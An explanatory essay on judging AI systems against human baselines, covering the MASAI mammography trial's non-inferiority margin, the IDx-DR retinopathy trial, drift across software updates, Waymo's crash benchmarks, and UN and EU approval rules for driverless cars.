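In Sweden, two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether an AI program could make many of the second readings unnecessary. Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, in *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, describe the procedure:

1. A computer assigns each woman's mammogram at random to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading.
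2. In the AI group, the program gives the mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with roughly a tenth of all mammograms at each score.
3. One radiologist reads a mammogram with a score of 1 to 9, and two read one with a score of 10. From a score of 8 upwards, the program also marks suspicious areas, which radiologists see after a first look without the marks.
4. Radiologists recall the women in the top 1% of risk for further tests, unless the program has obviously raised a false alarm.

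The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, or within two years of a woman's last screening. They generally have a worse prognosis than cancers found at screening. Counting them also provides a reference standard that doesn't depend on experts' opinions of the images.

The trial randomised 105,934 women between April 2021 and December 2022, and the researchers later excluded 19 of them. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) gives the final results. The table adds earlier counts from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer detected in the Mammography Screening* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) and the numbers of interval cancers from Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer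 screening*.

| | AI-supported reading | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The trial compared the AI group with a service that uses two readers, and at least one radiologist still read every mammogram in the AI group. The trial is therefore evidence about radiologists working with this program, not about the program alone. Two of the radiologists in *Leading Breast Radiologists Discuss the Recent Lancet Study on AI* (Hall, 2026) point out that American mammograms usually have only one reader. An American hospital therefore can't use the trial to learn how the program compares with its own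 service.

### Not much worse, but not shown to be better

The rate of interval cancers in the AI group was 0.88 times the rate in the other group, with a 95% interval of 0.65 to 1.18. The researchers had set the limit at 1.20, meaning they would tolerate at most 20% more interval cancers. The AI group passed because the whole 95% interval was below that limit.

The result makes it unlikely that AI-supported reading increases interval cancers by more than 20%. But the data fit anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase, so they don't establish a decrease. If the two services were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the observed 12% about 41% of the time. Hall nevertheless reports "significant decreases" in interval cancers. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel, correctly describes the reduction as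 nonsignificant.

Whether a machine passes such a trial depends on the trial's size as well as the machine's performance. The last three trials in the table below are invented. Their intervals come from a standard formula that reproduces MASAI's interval.

| Trial | Ratio | 95% interval | Verdict with a limit of 1.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASAI | 0.88 | 0.65 to 1.18 | Passes, not shown to be better |
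| Ten times as large | 0.88 | 0.80 to 0.97 | Passes, and better |
| MASAI's size, equal rates | 1.00 | 0.75 to 1.33 | Fails |
| Twenty times as large | 1.12 | 1.05 to 1.19 | Passes, but worse |

MASAI passed narrowly. Two more interval cancers in the AI group, 84 instead of 82, would have raised the upper end of the confidence interval to 1.21, and the trial would have failed. If the two services had truly been equal, a trial with so few interval cancers would have passed only about one time in four. Lång and colleagues had expected at least an 80% chance of passing, which would require many more interval cancers or a real advantage for AI. Even a lenient margin can be hard to meet in a trial with few events, while a very large trial can pass a machine that is definitely worse but within the margin.

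MASAI shows an improvement on other measures. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without it, and chance is unlikely to explain that difference or the difference in sensitivity. But sensitivity here means cancers found at screening as a share of those cancers plus interval cancers, so it rises when screening finds more cancers, even if just as many appear later. If screening had found the same 338 cancers in the AI group but 93 interval cancers had still appeared, sensitivity would have been 78.4%. About two-thirds of the improvement in sensitivity would have occurred without any fall in interval cancers.

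The AI group had 420 cancers in total and the double-reading group had 355, although randomisation should have given both groups about the same number. Presumably the double-reading group had dozens more undetected cancers. Some of these will show up at the next screening, but others might never cause harm, and finding those leads to needless treatment. The details are fairly reassuring, since 53 of the 76 additional cancers found at screening were invasive, and there was no increase in the lowest-grade non-invasive ones. However, the trial covered a single round of screening, and Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, notes that its outcomes included neither overdiagnosis nor deaths from breast cancer.

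### What a 20% margin allows

Double reading had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000 women, so a 20% margin allows up to about 2.11 with AI support. That is 0.35 more per 1,000, or about 19 more among the women in the AI group. Lång and colleagues say they set the margin by considering interval cancers together with radiologists' workload, but they give no formula. In the trial, AI support reduced readings by about 920 per 1,000 women, so at the limit of the margin there would have been about 2,600 fewer readings for each additional interval cancer.

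Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on whether other patients benefit from the savings, as in Mainz and colleagues' argument from cost. For example, shorter waits for women who already have symptoms could save more lives than are lost to the additional interval cancers.

Other figures from Lång and colleagues suggest that the margin was generous. They cite a meta-analysis in which a second reader found 0.44 more cancers per 1,000 women than a single reader. If at most four-fifths of those extra cancers would have become interval cancers without the second reader, a service that dropped the second reader and used no AI would still be within the margin. A margin should be narrow enough to rule that out, because otherwise an AI program could pass without contributing anything.

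They also report that only about 20–30% of interval cancers show highly suspicious signs on the previous mammogram. The rest were either hard to see or had not yet developed, and changing the reader would probably make little difference to them. If all the additional cancers came from the visible group, 20% more interval cancers would mean 67–100% more overlooked tumours. A percentage margin can look small because the outcome includes many cases that no reader could have prevented.

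The effect of a margin also depends on whether it is relative or absolute. MASAI's margin was relative, at 20%, so a service with twice as many interval cancers would have been allowed twice as many extra ones. *Annual versus less frequent mammographic surveillance*, a British trial without AI of mammograms after breast cancer surgery, set an absolute margin of 3 percentage points on survival. That allowed up to 30 more deaths from breast cancer per 1,000 women, while MASAI's margin allowed about one more interval cancer per 2,800 women, most of whom had never had breast cancer.

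A carelessly run trial is also more likely to pass a non-inferiority test, because mistakes tend to make the two groups more alike. Suppose an AI service leads to 30% more interval cancers, but half of the women assigned to it get standard reading by mistake. The trial would measure an increase of only about 15%, which is inside a 20% margin. In MASAI, 342 women in the AI group had standard reading because of software failures, but they were less than 1% of the group, too few to matter.

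### A fixed target for diabetic eye disease

Abràmoff, Lavin and colleagues (2018), in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*, tested a program called IDx-DR, which looks for diabetic retinopathy, damage to the retina caused by diabetes. In 2018 it became the first AI system in any field of medicine that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised to make a diagnosis without a clinician interpreting the image. The trial enrolled 900 people at ten primary care practices, where existing staff took the photographs after four hours of training. There was no comparison group of doctors. The program had to meet preset figures for detecting disease that was more than mild:

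| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Stated goal | 85% | 82.5% |
| Level the trial had to rule out | 75% | 77.5% |
| Result | 87.2% | 90.7% |
| 95% interval | 81.8% to 91.2% | 88.3% to 92.7% |

The program beat both stated goals, but the formal test of success used the lower figures in the second row. This doesn't matter for specificity, because the whole interval is above 82.5%. For sensitivity, the trial ruled out a true figure of 75% but not one of 84%. With 198 ill patients in the analysis, a measured sensitivity of about 82% would have passed the formal test. Anyone who quotes a fixed target should therefore say whether the measured score had to reach it or the trial had to show that the true figure was higher.

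The reference standard was demanding. Certified photographers took a second set of images with a different camera, in stereo and covering more than twice as much of the retina, and three experienced readers at a centre in Wisconsin graded them by majority vote. An almost identical version of the program had reached 97% sensitivity on a laboratory dataset, where experts judged the same images as the program. Much of the ten-point drop in the trial probably came from the better reference images and from having ordinary clinic staff take the program's photographs. A laboratory score would therefore have been a poor guide to the program's performance in the trial.

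Abràmoff and colleagues cite earlier studies in which ophthalmologists who examined the eye directly had a sensitivity of 33%, 34% or 73% by the same grading scale. By that evidence, even the 75% sensitivity that the trial had to rule out was higher than an average specialist's. They say the trial's thresholds reflected expected enrolment and regulatory requirements, but don't derive them from the harm of a miss or a false alarm. A single overall sensitivity also gives mild and dangerous cases the same weight. The program missed 25 of the 198 ill patients, but it caught all 16 with the most advanced form of the disease.

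Forty other participants had no grade from the reading centre. If the program had been wrong about all of them, its sensitivity would have been 80.7%, below the stated goal but still high enough to rule out 75%.

The practical alternative was often no examination, since fewer than half of people with diabetes had their eyes checked as often as doctors recommended. If specialists find 73% of cases but only half the patients attend, they will find about 37 of every 100 cases. A program with 87% sensitivity will find 87 if everyone has the photographs taken at a routine visit. Later evidence suggests that such programs reach more people. *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* describes a randomised trial in which an autonomous AI system raised the share of young people with diabetes who completed screening to 100%. According to *Artificial intelligence in retinal care*, the maker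 of IDx-DR reports that over 1,000 clinics have the system and, unusually, accepts contractual liability for the results.

Accuracy in everyday use is harder to establish. A rival system, EyeArt, had a sensitivity of 95.7% in 30,405 consecutive screenings in England, where researchers could check its results. But as *Active Learning Under Expert-Budget Constraints* observes, removing the clinician also removes a continual source of feedback. A clinic that relies on the program may not discover a wrongly cleared patient until that patient's sight deteriorates.

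A fixed target made a small trial possible. About a quarter of the patients had the disease, so 900 people were enough, whereas MASAI needed over 100,000 because fewer than two women in 1,000 had an interval cancer. But a fixed target doesn't show whether the new service is better than the old one. MASAI also had a fixed target, as a safety check after about 80,000 women had joined. AI-supported reading had to find more than three cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 for double reading, but it could have found two-fifths fewer than double reading and still met the target.

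### Who should choose the margin

A wide margin benefits developers and short-staffed hospitals, while patients bear the additional misses. Patients should therefore have a say in setting the margin, and they need to see the trade-off in concrete terms. A panel of patients could discuss "up to one more interval cancer for every 2,800 women, in exchange for 2,600 fewer readings by radiologists" more easily than a "twenty per cent non-inferiority margin". Statisticians can then work out how large the trial has to be.

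England has begun a trial called EDITH, in which patients had some influence on the margin. It launched in November 2026 and is set to involve nearly 700,000 women over three years, according to CNA's *England launches world's largest AI-aided breast cancer screening trial* (2026). The trial's entry in a public registry, ISRCTN's *Artificial intelligence to help healthcare professionals detect cancer* (2025), describes two AI-supported services, one that uses AI as the second reader and one that uses it to decide which mammograms need two human readers. Each has to do the following in comparison with standard double reading:

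- find at least one more cancer per 1,000 women, a figure based on MASAI
- recall no more than two additional women per 1,000, a margin that researchers set in consultation with patient and public representatives

EDITH therefore requires AI to be better at finding cancer and not much worse at avoiding false alarms. MASAI might not have met the second requirement. Its AI group had 1.5 more recalls per 1,000 women, but the upper end of the 95% interval is about 3.2.

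Separate limits can also exclude a good service. Suppose an AI service finds three more cancers per 1,000 women than double reading does, and recalls five more women. Only two of those extra recalls are needless, so almost anyone would prefer the AI service, but it would fail. A limit on expected loss would avoid this, but the researchers would have to agree on the weights. They would also have to allow for overdiagnosis, because EDITH's main analysis counts detecting a cancer that would never have caused harm as a success. That analysis will come before the count of interval cancers is complete.

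### Successive margins and updated software

A small permitted loss can become a large one if regulators allow it repeatedly. If each new version of a screening program is allowed to lead to 20% more interval cancers than the last, four versions could double the rate. Drug researchers call this bio-creep. The danger is greater for software, because a company can update a program far more quickly than it can develop a drug.

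Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a company that kept submitting updates to a diagnostic program. The permitted margin was five percentage points for both sensitivity and specificity. Each update was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other, and the two measures switched places with each update. Every update was acceptable compared with the one before, but each pair of updates left the program 1.25 points worse on both measures. When the approval rule compared updates only with the latest approved version, the program ended up significantly worse than the original.

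Comparing every update with the original program prevents a large drop in performance from that starting point, but lets the company give up any later improvement. A fixed target has the same weakness, because a successor to IDx-DR could be less sensitive than the original and still meet an unchanged target. This is a practical question because the company has since tested a successor with a cheaper handheld camera that photographs less of the retina, according to *Mitigation of AI adoption bias through an improved autonomous AI system*.

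Feng and colleagues propose comparing each update with every version approved so far, and limiting the expected number of wrong approvals over a period. In their simulations, this controlled the decline but also slowed good updates. When the company was improving its program quickly, the final approved version was about four points worse than under the looser rule. The method can't control errors indefinitely without greatly slowing good updates, so they suggest that human experts might carry out a full review every couple of years. The guarantees also assume that the patient population doesn't change, which is unrealistic over many years.

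MASAI tested version 1.7 of a program that now has a version 2.1. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared the two on past mammograms. The newer version gave the highest risk score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, the outcome MASAI's margin applied to, the share was 44.5% with the new version and 45.0% with the old. These results show no sign of a decline, but a study of past images can't show how radiologists will respond to the new scores.

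### Harms too rare for a trial

Some harms are too rare for even a large trial to measure. Suppose a fault in a screening program leads to a fatal delay for one woman in 20,000. In a group the size of MASAI's, it would cause two or three deaths, which nobody could distinguish from the deaths that occur anyway. In a country that screens a million women a year, it would cause 50 deaths annually. The retinopathy trial was much smaller, with 819 people in its analysis, so a problem that affects one patient in 1,000 had a 44% chance of not appearing at all.

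The same limit applies to small groups of patients. Abràmoff and colleagues found no significant difference in accuracy by race, but only 12 of the 819 patients were Asian, so the trial could have missed much lower accuracy for Asian patients. MASAI collected no data on race or ethnicity.

A trial can also miss harm because its target covers only one disease. An ophthalmologist who checks for retinopathy may notice other problems, while IDx-DR reports only on retinopathy. Six of the 819 people had signs that can indicate glaucoma but got a clear result from IDx-DR, and Abràmoff and colleagues estimate that about two of them had the disease. With so few cases, the true rate could be several times higher or close to zero. To measure the rate, a health service would have to follow thousands of people with clear results and record every eye disease that doctors later found.

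## Crash records of driverless cars and the human benchmark

A machine in daily use can build up a much larger record than a clinical trial, which may be too small to reveal a rare harm. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's robotaxis had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five American urban areas.

However, nobody assigned those miles to driverless cars at random, so there is no control group like the women who got standard double reading in the Swedish mammography trial. Researchers instead use police records of other cars on other trips to estimate how many crashes people would have had over the same miles. This estimate, called the human benchmark, depends heavily on how they construct it.

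### How Waymo builds its benchmark

Waymo publishes its comparison online, along with the underlying counts. The method has four main steps:

1. Take Waymo's crashes from the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator. Keep those in which anyone was hurt or an airbag went off, whoever was at fault.
2. Take human drivers' crashes from police records in the same counties. NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes never reach the police, so divide the human injury rate by 0.68.
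3. Leave out freeways, where Waymo has driven few miles.
4. Reweight the human figures so that each part of a city counts in proportion to the miles Waymo drives there.

Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, even if the car may have helped to cause them, for example by making another driver swerve into a tree. Police records also omit vehicles that nothing touched, so the human benchmark has the same exclusion.

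Waymo has 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, which is 82% lower than the human rate of 3.77 after correction for unreported crashes. Without the correction, the human rate would be about 2.56 and Waymo's would be 74% lower. The correction uses a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported, and Waymo acknowledges that under-reporting may vary between cities. Waymo makes no correction for airbag or serious-injury crashes, which probably makes human drivers look slightly better than they are.

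Suppose people in some city have 6 injury crashes per million miles downtown and 2 in the suburbs. They do a fifth of their driving downtown, so their average is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does four-fifths of its driving downtown should be compared with a human average reweighted to match, which is 5.2. If the fleet had 3 injury crashes per million miles, its rate would be slightly higher than the first average but 42% lower than the second. Waymo's adjustment covers place but not time of day, because the human mileage data are annual averages. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do more than their share of late driving, the benchmark is too low and understates their advantage.

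Researchers also have to use the same unit to count crashes by driverless cars and by human drivers. In 2022, American police recorded 5.9 million crashes involving 10.5 million vehicles, or 1.9 crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own cars that crashes, so its rate should be compared with 3.3. If it were compared with 1.9, a fleet that crashed as often as human drivers would look more than 70% worse.

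### Results through June 2026

The expected counts below are the benchmark's estimates for human drivers over Waymo's miles. Both sets of counts are approximate and are calculated from Waymo's published percentages.

| Type of crash | Waymo, per million miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's count | Expected count | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 3 | 58 | 95% |
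| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 80 | 437 | 82% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 183 | 1,024 | 82% |

Chance is very unlikely to explain the gap between 3 and 58 crashes, even though three is a small number. A standard 95% interval for a count of three runs from about 0.6 to 8.8, which corresponds to a reduction of 85% to 99%. The count could rise, because Waymo classes a crash as serious only after obtaining a police report that confirms it. If three more crashes turned out to be serious, the reduction would still be about 90%.

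Waymo's advantage varies with the type of crash. Its cars had 15 injury crashes at intersections, compared with the 404 predicted by the benchmark. They had 88 front-to-rear injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169, and those 88 account for almost half of all Waymo's injury crashes.

### An independent count

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo with human drivers using crashes from 2021 to 2024. The researchers removed minor crashes from the driverless cars' record instead of adding unreported crashes to the human drivers' record. They judged from each incident's description whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police, ignoring damage to expensive sensors. They judged that 22% of 736 crashes involving several companies' cars were or might be reportable. Waymo cars without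 a driver accounted for 64 of those.

Over about 50 million miles, Waymo had 1.28 reportable crashes per million miles, 68% fewer than the 4.06 for human drivers in the same urban areas. It had 14 injury crashes, 81% fewer than the roughly 75 human drivers would have had. Its overall crash rate was 76% lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71% lower in Los Angeles and 35% lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was about 3% higher, but Waymo had only two crashes there, and one fewer would have made its rate 48% lower than the human rate.

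The judgments about which crashes were reportable are subjective, but they probably don't favour Waymo. Police were involved in only 68% of the crashes that Teoh and colleagues were confident a person would have reported, so their count seems to include some that the police never heard about.

The two analyses report almost the same reduction in injury crashes, but from very different rates:

| Injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's analysis | IIHS |
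|---|---|---|
| Driverless cars, all areas | 0.67 | 0.28 |
| Human drivers, all areas | 3.77 | 1.49 |
| Reduction, all areas | 82% | 81% |
| Driverless cars, San Francisco | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Human drivers, San Francisco | 6.71 | 1.27 |
| Reduction, San Francisco | 90% | 76% |

Waymo counts any alleged injury, whereas Teoh and colleagues usually left out a crash in which someone complained of pain and then drove away. Waymo also adds unreported crashes to the human benchmark and gives more weight to the streets its cars use. Each analysis treats human and driverless crashes roughly consistently, so the ratios of driverless to human crash rates are similar in both, even though the rates themselves differ between the analyses by a factor of about 2.5.

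San Francisco shows how much the choice of area can affect the human benchmark. The IIHS benchmark covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo's cars mostly drove in San Francisco itself. The human crash rate Waymo uses there is more than five times the IIHS one. Correcting for unreported crashes explains a factor of about 1.5, and most of the rest probably comes from geography. If San Francisco's streets are riskier than those around it, the IIHS figures understate Waymo's advantage. But Waymo's crash rate of 0.67 is about 64% lower even than the IIHS human rate corrected for unreported crashes, so the size of the advantage depends on reweighting but its existence doesn't.

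Koopman and Widen imagined other drivers rear-ending robotaxis twice as often as human-driven cars. In the IIHS data, other drivers rear-ended Waymo's cars 40% less often than human-driven cars. That gap could be chance, but a doubling is very unlikely. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another car 91% less often than human drivers, a figure based on only two crashes.

### Why deaths are harder to compare

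*We Still Don't Know if Robotaxis Are Safer Than Human Drivers* (Zipper, 2026) reports that Waymo's cars had been involved in two fatal crashes in about 127 million miles, though they weren't directly responsible for either. Matthew Raifman, a road safety researcher at Berkeley, told Zipper that this was a worse record than the average American driver's. Waymo's one fatal crash per 64 million miles does look worse than the average driver's one death per 80 million.

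The human figure counts deaths, while the Waymo figure counts vehicles involved in fatal crashes. If two cars collide and one person dies, that is one death but two vehicle involvements. The IIHS data also count vehicles, and include 4,895 human involvements in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. At that rate, human drivers would have had about 2.8 involvements in 127 million miles, compared with Waymo's two. Waymo no longer looks worse than human drivers on this measure, but the numbers are too small to show that it is better.

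RAND took up this problem in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report that Zipper quotes. It concluded that showing the cars were safe would take "hundreds of millions of miles and sometimes hundreds of billions of miles". The lowest requirement is for a fleet that has no fatal crashes at all. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) gives the standard formula:

miles needed = −ln(α) / human rate of fatal crashes per mile

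Here α is the accepted chance of passing a fleet that is really no safer than people. For a chance of 5%, −ln(α) is about 3, so the fleet has to cover three times the average distance between human fatal crashes without having one. Each fatal crash that does happen raises the requirement. The table gives the miles needed, in millions, for two assumptions about human drivers:

| Fatal crashes involving the fleet | Humans have one per 45 million miles | Humans have one per 80 million miles |
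|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 240 |
| 2 | 286 | 504 |
| 3 | 352 | 620 |

Waymo's 271 million miles would have been enough if its cars had been in no fatal crashes. With two, that mileage falls slightly short even in the first column, which uses the right unit but describes whole urban areas instead of Waymo's own streets. The company doesn't report deaths separately, but its count of serious crashes includes fatal ones, so there can't have been more than about three fatal crashes by June unless police reports are missing. Human drivers would have had about six. A fleet no safer than human drivers would have two or fewer about 6% of the time and three or fewer about 15% of the time.

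A company also can't fairly repeat the test every few months until it passes, because each attempt is another chance to pass by luck.

One more fatal crash can change the answer, because going from two to three adds 66 million miles to the requirement in the first column. In August 2026 a man died in Dallas after a car hit him and he then hit a Waymo in the opposite lane, according to police cited in CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car* (2026). Counting by involvement puts such a death on Waymo's record even though another car hit the man first. This crash isn't in the comparison because it happened after the June cut-off and outside the five areas covered.

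Smaller advantages take much longer to establish. Driverless cars with half the fatal crash rate per mile of human drivers would need roughly 900 million miles for an 80% chance of showing that they were safer, and more than 6 billion if their rate were only 20% lower. Koopman told Zipper that a clear comparison would be possible at around 2 billion miles. Waymo's fleet was driving over 4 million miles a week in June 2026, according to Waymo (2026), and at that pace would take another eight years to reach that total. Waymo's director of safety research accepts that there aren't yet enough miles for conclusions about fatal crashes alone.

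### Which human drivers to compare with

The average driver's record includes crashes by people who were drunk, drowsy or looking at a phone. Waymo once put more emphasis on a stricter benchmark. *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) warned against comparing the company's cars only with drivers at their worst, and sought a benchmark based on "a nominal safe driver's behavior". Waymo still uses a model of an unimpaired, attentive driver when it tests how well its cars avoid collisions. For crash rates it compares its cars with all drivers, because it wants to measure the cars' effect on current road safety and because nobody knows how many miles people drive while sober and attentive.

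Both reasons are sound, but they don't show whether the cars drive better than a good driver. A rough calculation suggests that the cars have a large margin. If removing impaired and distracted drivers halved the human rate of injury crashes, Waymo's rate would still be 64% lower. Waymo would lose this advantage only if the remaining drivers had less than a fifth of the average crash rate. Some very careful drivers may be that safe, but nobody has measured how many.

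A robotaxi is also newer than most cars on the road, so some of its advantage could come from the vehicle rather than the computer driver. Koopman and Widen's example of automatic emergency braking makes this a serious objection. The best evidence is an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), Waymo had 92% fewer bodily injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models with modern safety features. For property damage, the figures were 88% and 86%. The injury figures imply that people in newer cars had roughly a fifth fewer injury claims than average, so having a newer car explains only a small part of the gap between Waymo and drivers in general.

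Empty cars are a bigger complication. In the IIHS study, about half of the Waymo cars in driverless crashes had nobody inside, while a human-driven car always has at least one person who could be hurt. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, found that someone was hurt in 28% of a set of driverless crashes, compared with 66% of crashes involving human-driven cars. The share was 44% for driverless cars with passengers, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference between driverless and human-driven cars.

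Counting airbag crashes avoids this problem, because airbags go off whether or not anyone is in the seat. Waymo points out that these crashes fell by about as much as injury crashes. It also doesn't adjust the airbag figures for unreported crashes. The 82% reduction in airbag crashes is therefore probably the best single measure of how well the cars avoid violent collisions.

A comparison of how well the computer drives should adjust for empty cars, but an estimate of how many people get hurt should leave them in and also count the extra traffic. Zipper calculates that if automated cars were 20% safer but increased total driving by 30%, crashes would rise by 4%. With Waymo's 82% reduction, its cars would have to drive more than five miles for every mile of human driving they replaced before injury crashes rose. But a robotaxi trip that replaces a train journey removes no human driving, so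 any crash on that trip adds to the total.

### Other roads, other companies and new software

Waymo's cars drive on mapped city streets, and Henry Liu, an engineering professor at the University of Michigan, told Zipper that most of those streets had speed limits of 35 miles an hour or less. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with limits of 25 or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Restricting the benchmark to the same cities and leaving out freeways helps make the comparison fair for the places where Waymo operates, but the comparison can't show how the cars would do on a rural highway or in snow. Results from Atlanta, where Waymo had 87% fewer injury crashes in its first 8.6 million miles, suggest the advantage carries over to another large city.

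Waymo's crash record may not carry over to another company. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that companies have to report crashes but not mileage, and only Waymo publishes its driverless miles voluntarily. Without mileage, nobody can calculate a crash rate. California did collect mileage from some early driverless services, and *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) used it to compare them with human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco. Waymo had fewer crashes per mile than the human drivers, while Cruise, a General Motors company that has since closed, had significantly more. A regulator who judged all driverless cars by Waymo's record would have thought Cruise safer than it was.

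Jang works around the missing mileage by comparing types of crash, so that every company can be included. Crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path made up a much smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers', and so did single-vehicle crashes. In rear-end crashes, the driverless car was rarely the one that hit the other from behind. But this comparison can't replace mileage, because a company could have the same mix of crashes as a safe rival and ten times as many per mile.

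Waymo's crash record combines many versions of its software. Koopman argues that companies should "reset the odometer" after a major update, because a bad one could make the cars dangerous overnight. Waymo replies that dividing the miles into smaller portions leaves too few crashes to analyse. That is true of deaths, but less so of injuries. Over a week of 4 million miles, human drivers would have about 15 injury crashes according to the benchmark, while Waymo averages about three. If an update made the cars as dangerous as human drivers, a few weeks of reports would show it. A regulator could therefore track injuries separately for each major version and rely on pre-release testing to assess the risk of deaths.

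### Whether human driving is too low a bar

Streetsblog's *Waymo Surpasses The Way-Too-Low Human Driver Safety Bar* accepts the IIHS results but calls "safer than humans" an unlivable standard. More than 40,000 people die on American roads each year, and Zipper notes that Americans are several times more likely to die in a crash than people in other rich countries. Helsinki and Oslo, which had no robotaxis, have each gone a full year without a pedestrian or cyclist death. Both writers would rather see money and political effort go into measures such as public transport and safer streets.

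This is a strong objection to making robotaxis a government's main road safety policy, but a weaker objection to allowing them, because a city can both lower its speed limits and license robotaxis. If a ban leads people to take the same trips in human-driven cars, they face the crash risk of their own city's drivers, however safe Oslo's roads are. The high American death rate is a better reason to keep raising the requirement as human driving improves than to ban robotaxis. At least for injuries, Waymo's record would already meet a much stricter requirement than "better than average". If Waymo reduced deaths by as much as injuries, the reduction would exceed the 75–80% that the researchers in Tianjin proposed.

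Crash rates also leave out some of the harm that robotaxis do. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymos stopped in the road and jammed major intersections. Waymo issued a recall the same month because its cars had been driving past stopped school buses. Streetsblog reports that they have also blocked emergency vehicles. A patient can die because an ambulance arrives late, even if there is no collision, so a city would have to record such delays separately.

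Early in 2026 a Waymo hit a nine-year-old child in a school zone in Santa Monica, California, causing minor injuries. Teoh and colleagues report that the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, opened an inquiry. The crash belongs to a category in which Waymo had seven injury crashes by June and human drivers would have had about 93. Those figures don't show whether an attentive driver who knew children were nearby would have slowed down enough to miss the child. To answer that, investigators have to work out what the car could detect and how fast it was going, then compare its behaviour with that of a careful and competent driver. If such a driver would have stopped in time, Waymo has a fault to fix, however good its average is.

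## What regulators require before approval

Lawmakers have begun to write the standard of a careful and competent driver into the rules for approving driverless cars. Investigators use the same standard when they ask whether such a driver would have stopped for a child. These rules show which baseline institutions choose when they have to commit to one. They are weaker evidence of which baseline is best, because regulators also have to consider foreign rules, delays to industry and what they can measure.

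### The UN driving rules

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for cars that drive themselves. The cars must be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver" (Sandhu, Sutherland and Smith, 2026, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*). The rules come in two versions because countries approve cars differently. In the European Union, Japan and South Korea, an authority has to approve a car before anyone can sell it. These countries use Regulation 185, which is binding, and an approval in one country counts in the others. The United States, Canada and China get a parallel text that is not binding until a country writes it into its own law.

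Regulation 185 is not yet in force. A United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July gives governments six months to object, and unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect around the end of January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had given an earlier estimate of about a month.

A manufacturer has to do four main things:

1. Run a safety management system, meaning company procedures for finding and reducing risks throughout the car's life, and have it audited.
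2. Write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that the car poses no unreasonable risk in the conditions it is designed for.
3. Support the safety case with simulations, track tests and road tests, and show that the simulations are credible.
4. Record data once the cars are in use, report serious events promptly and submit safety figures every year.

Fixed pass marks play a small part in the regulations for automated driving systems (ADS). A co-chair of the drafting group explained at a March meeting that the rules rely more on the safety case, the management system and later monitoring than on strict tests. The meeting record appears in *Draft Guidance and Interpretation Document for the ADS Regulations* (2026), a page on GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

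This leaves the manufacturer to work out what "competent and careful" means in practice. In May 2026 Britain proposed guidance under which each manufacturer would explain how it applies the phrase, according to GlobalAutoRegs (2026). A manufacturer could compare its car with a model of a reference driver, or check it against a list of good driving behaviours.

A company can make its own test easier by choosing a reference driver who reacts more slowly. At 30 miles an hour, a driver who takes 0.75 seconds to react travels about 10 metres before braking, and one who takes 1.5 seconds travels about 20. Two cars could therefore both meet the standard but differ widely in safety, unless the authorities require the same driver model. The guidance is still a draft. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN* (2026) lists March 2027 as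 the possible adoption date. GlobalAutoRegs also lists competent-and-careful assessments on the agenda of a working group that meets from 7 December 2026.

### The European Union's earlier rule

The EU's earlier rule for fully driverless vehicles, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), uses a different comparator. Its original text defines an unreasonable risk as an overall risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, so the baseline is the current human-driven service, including its bad drivers.

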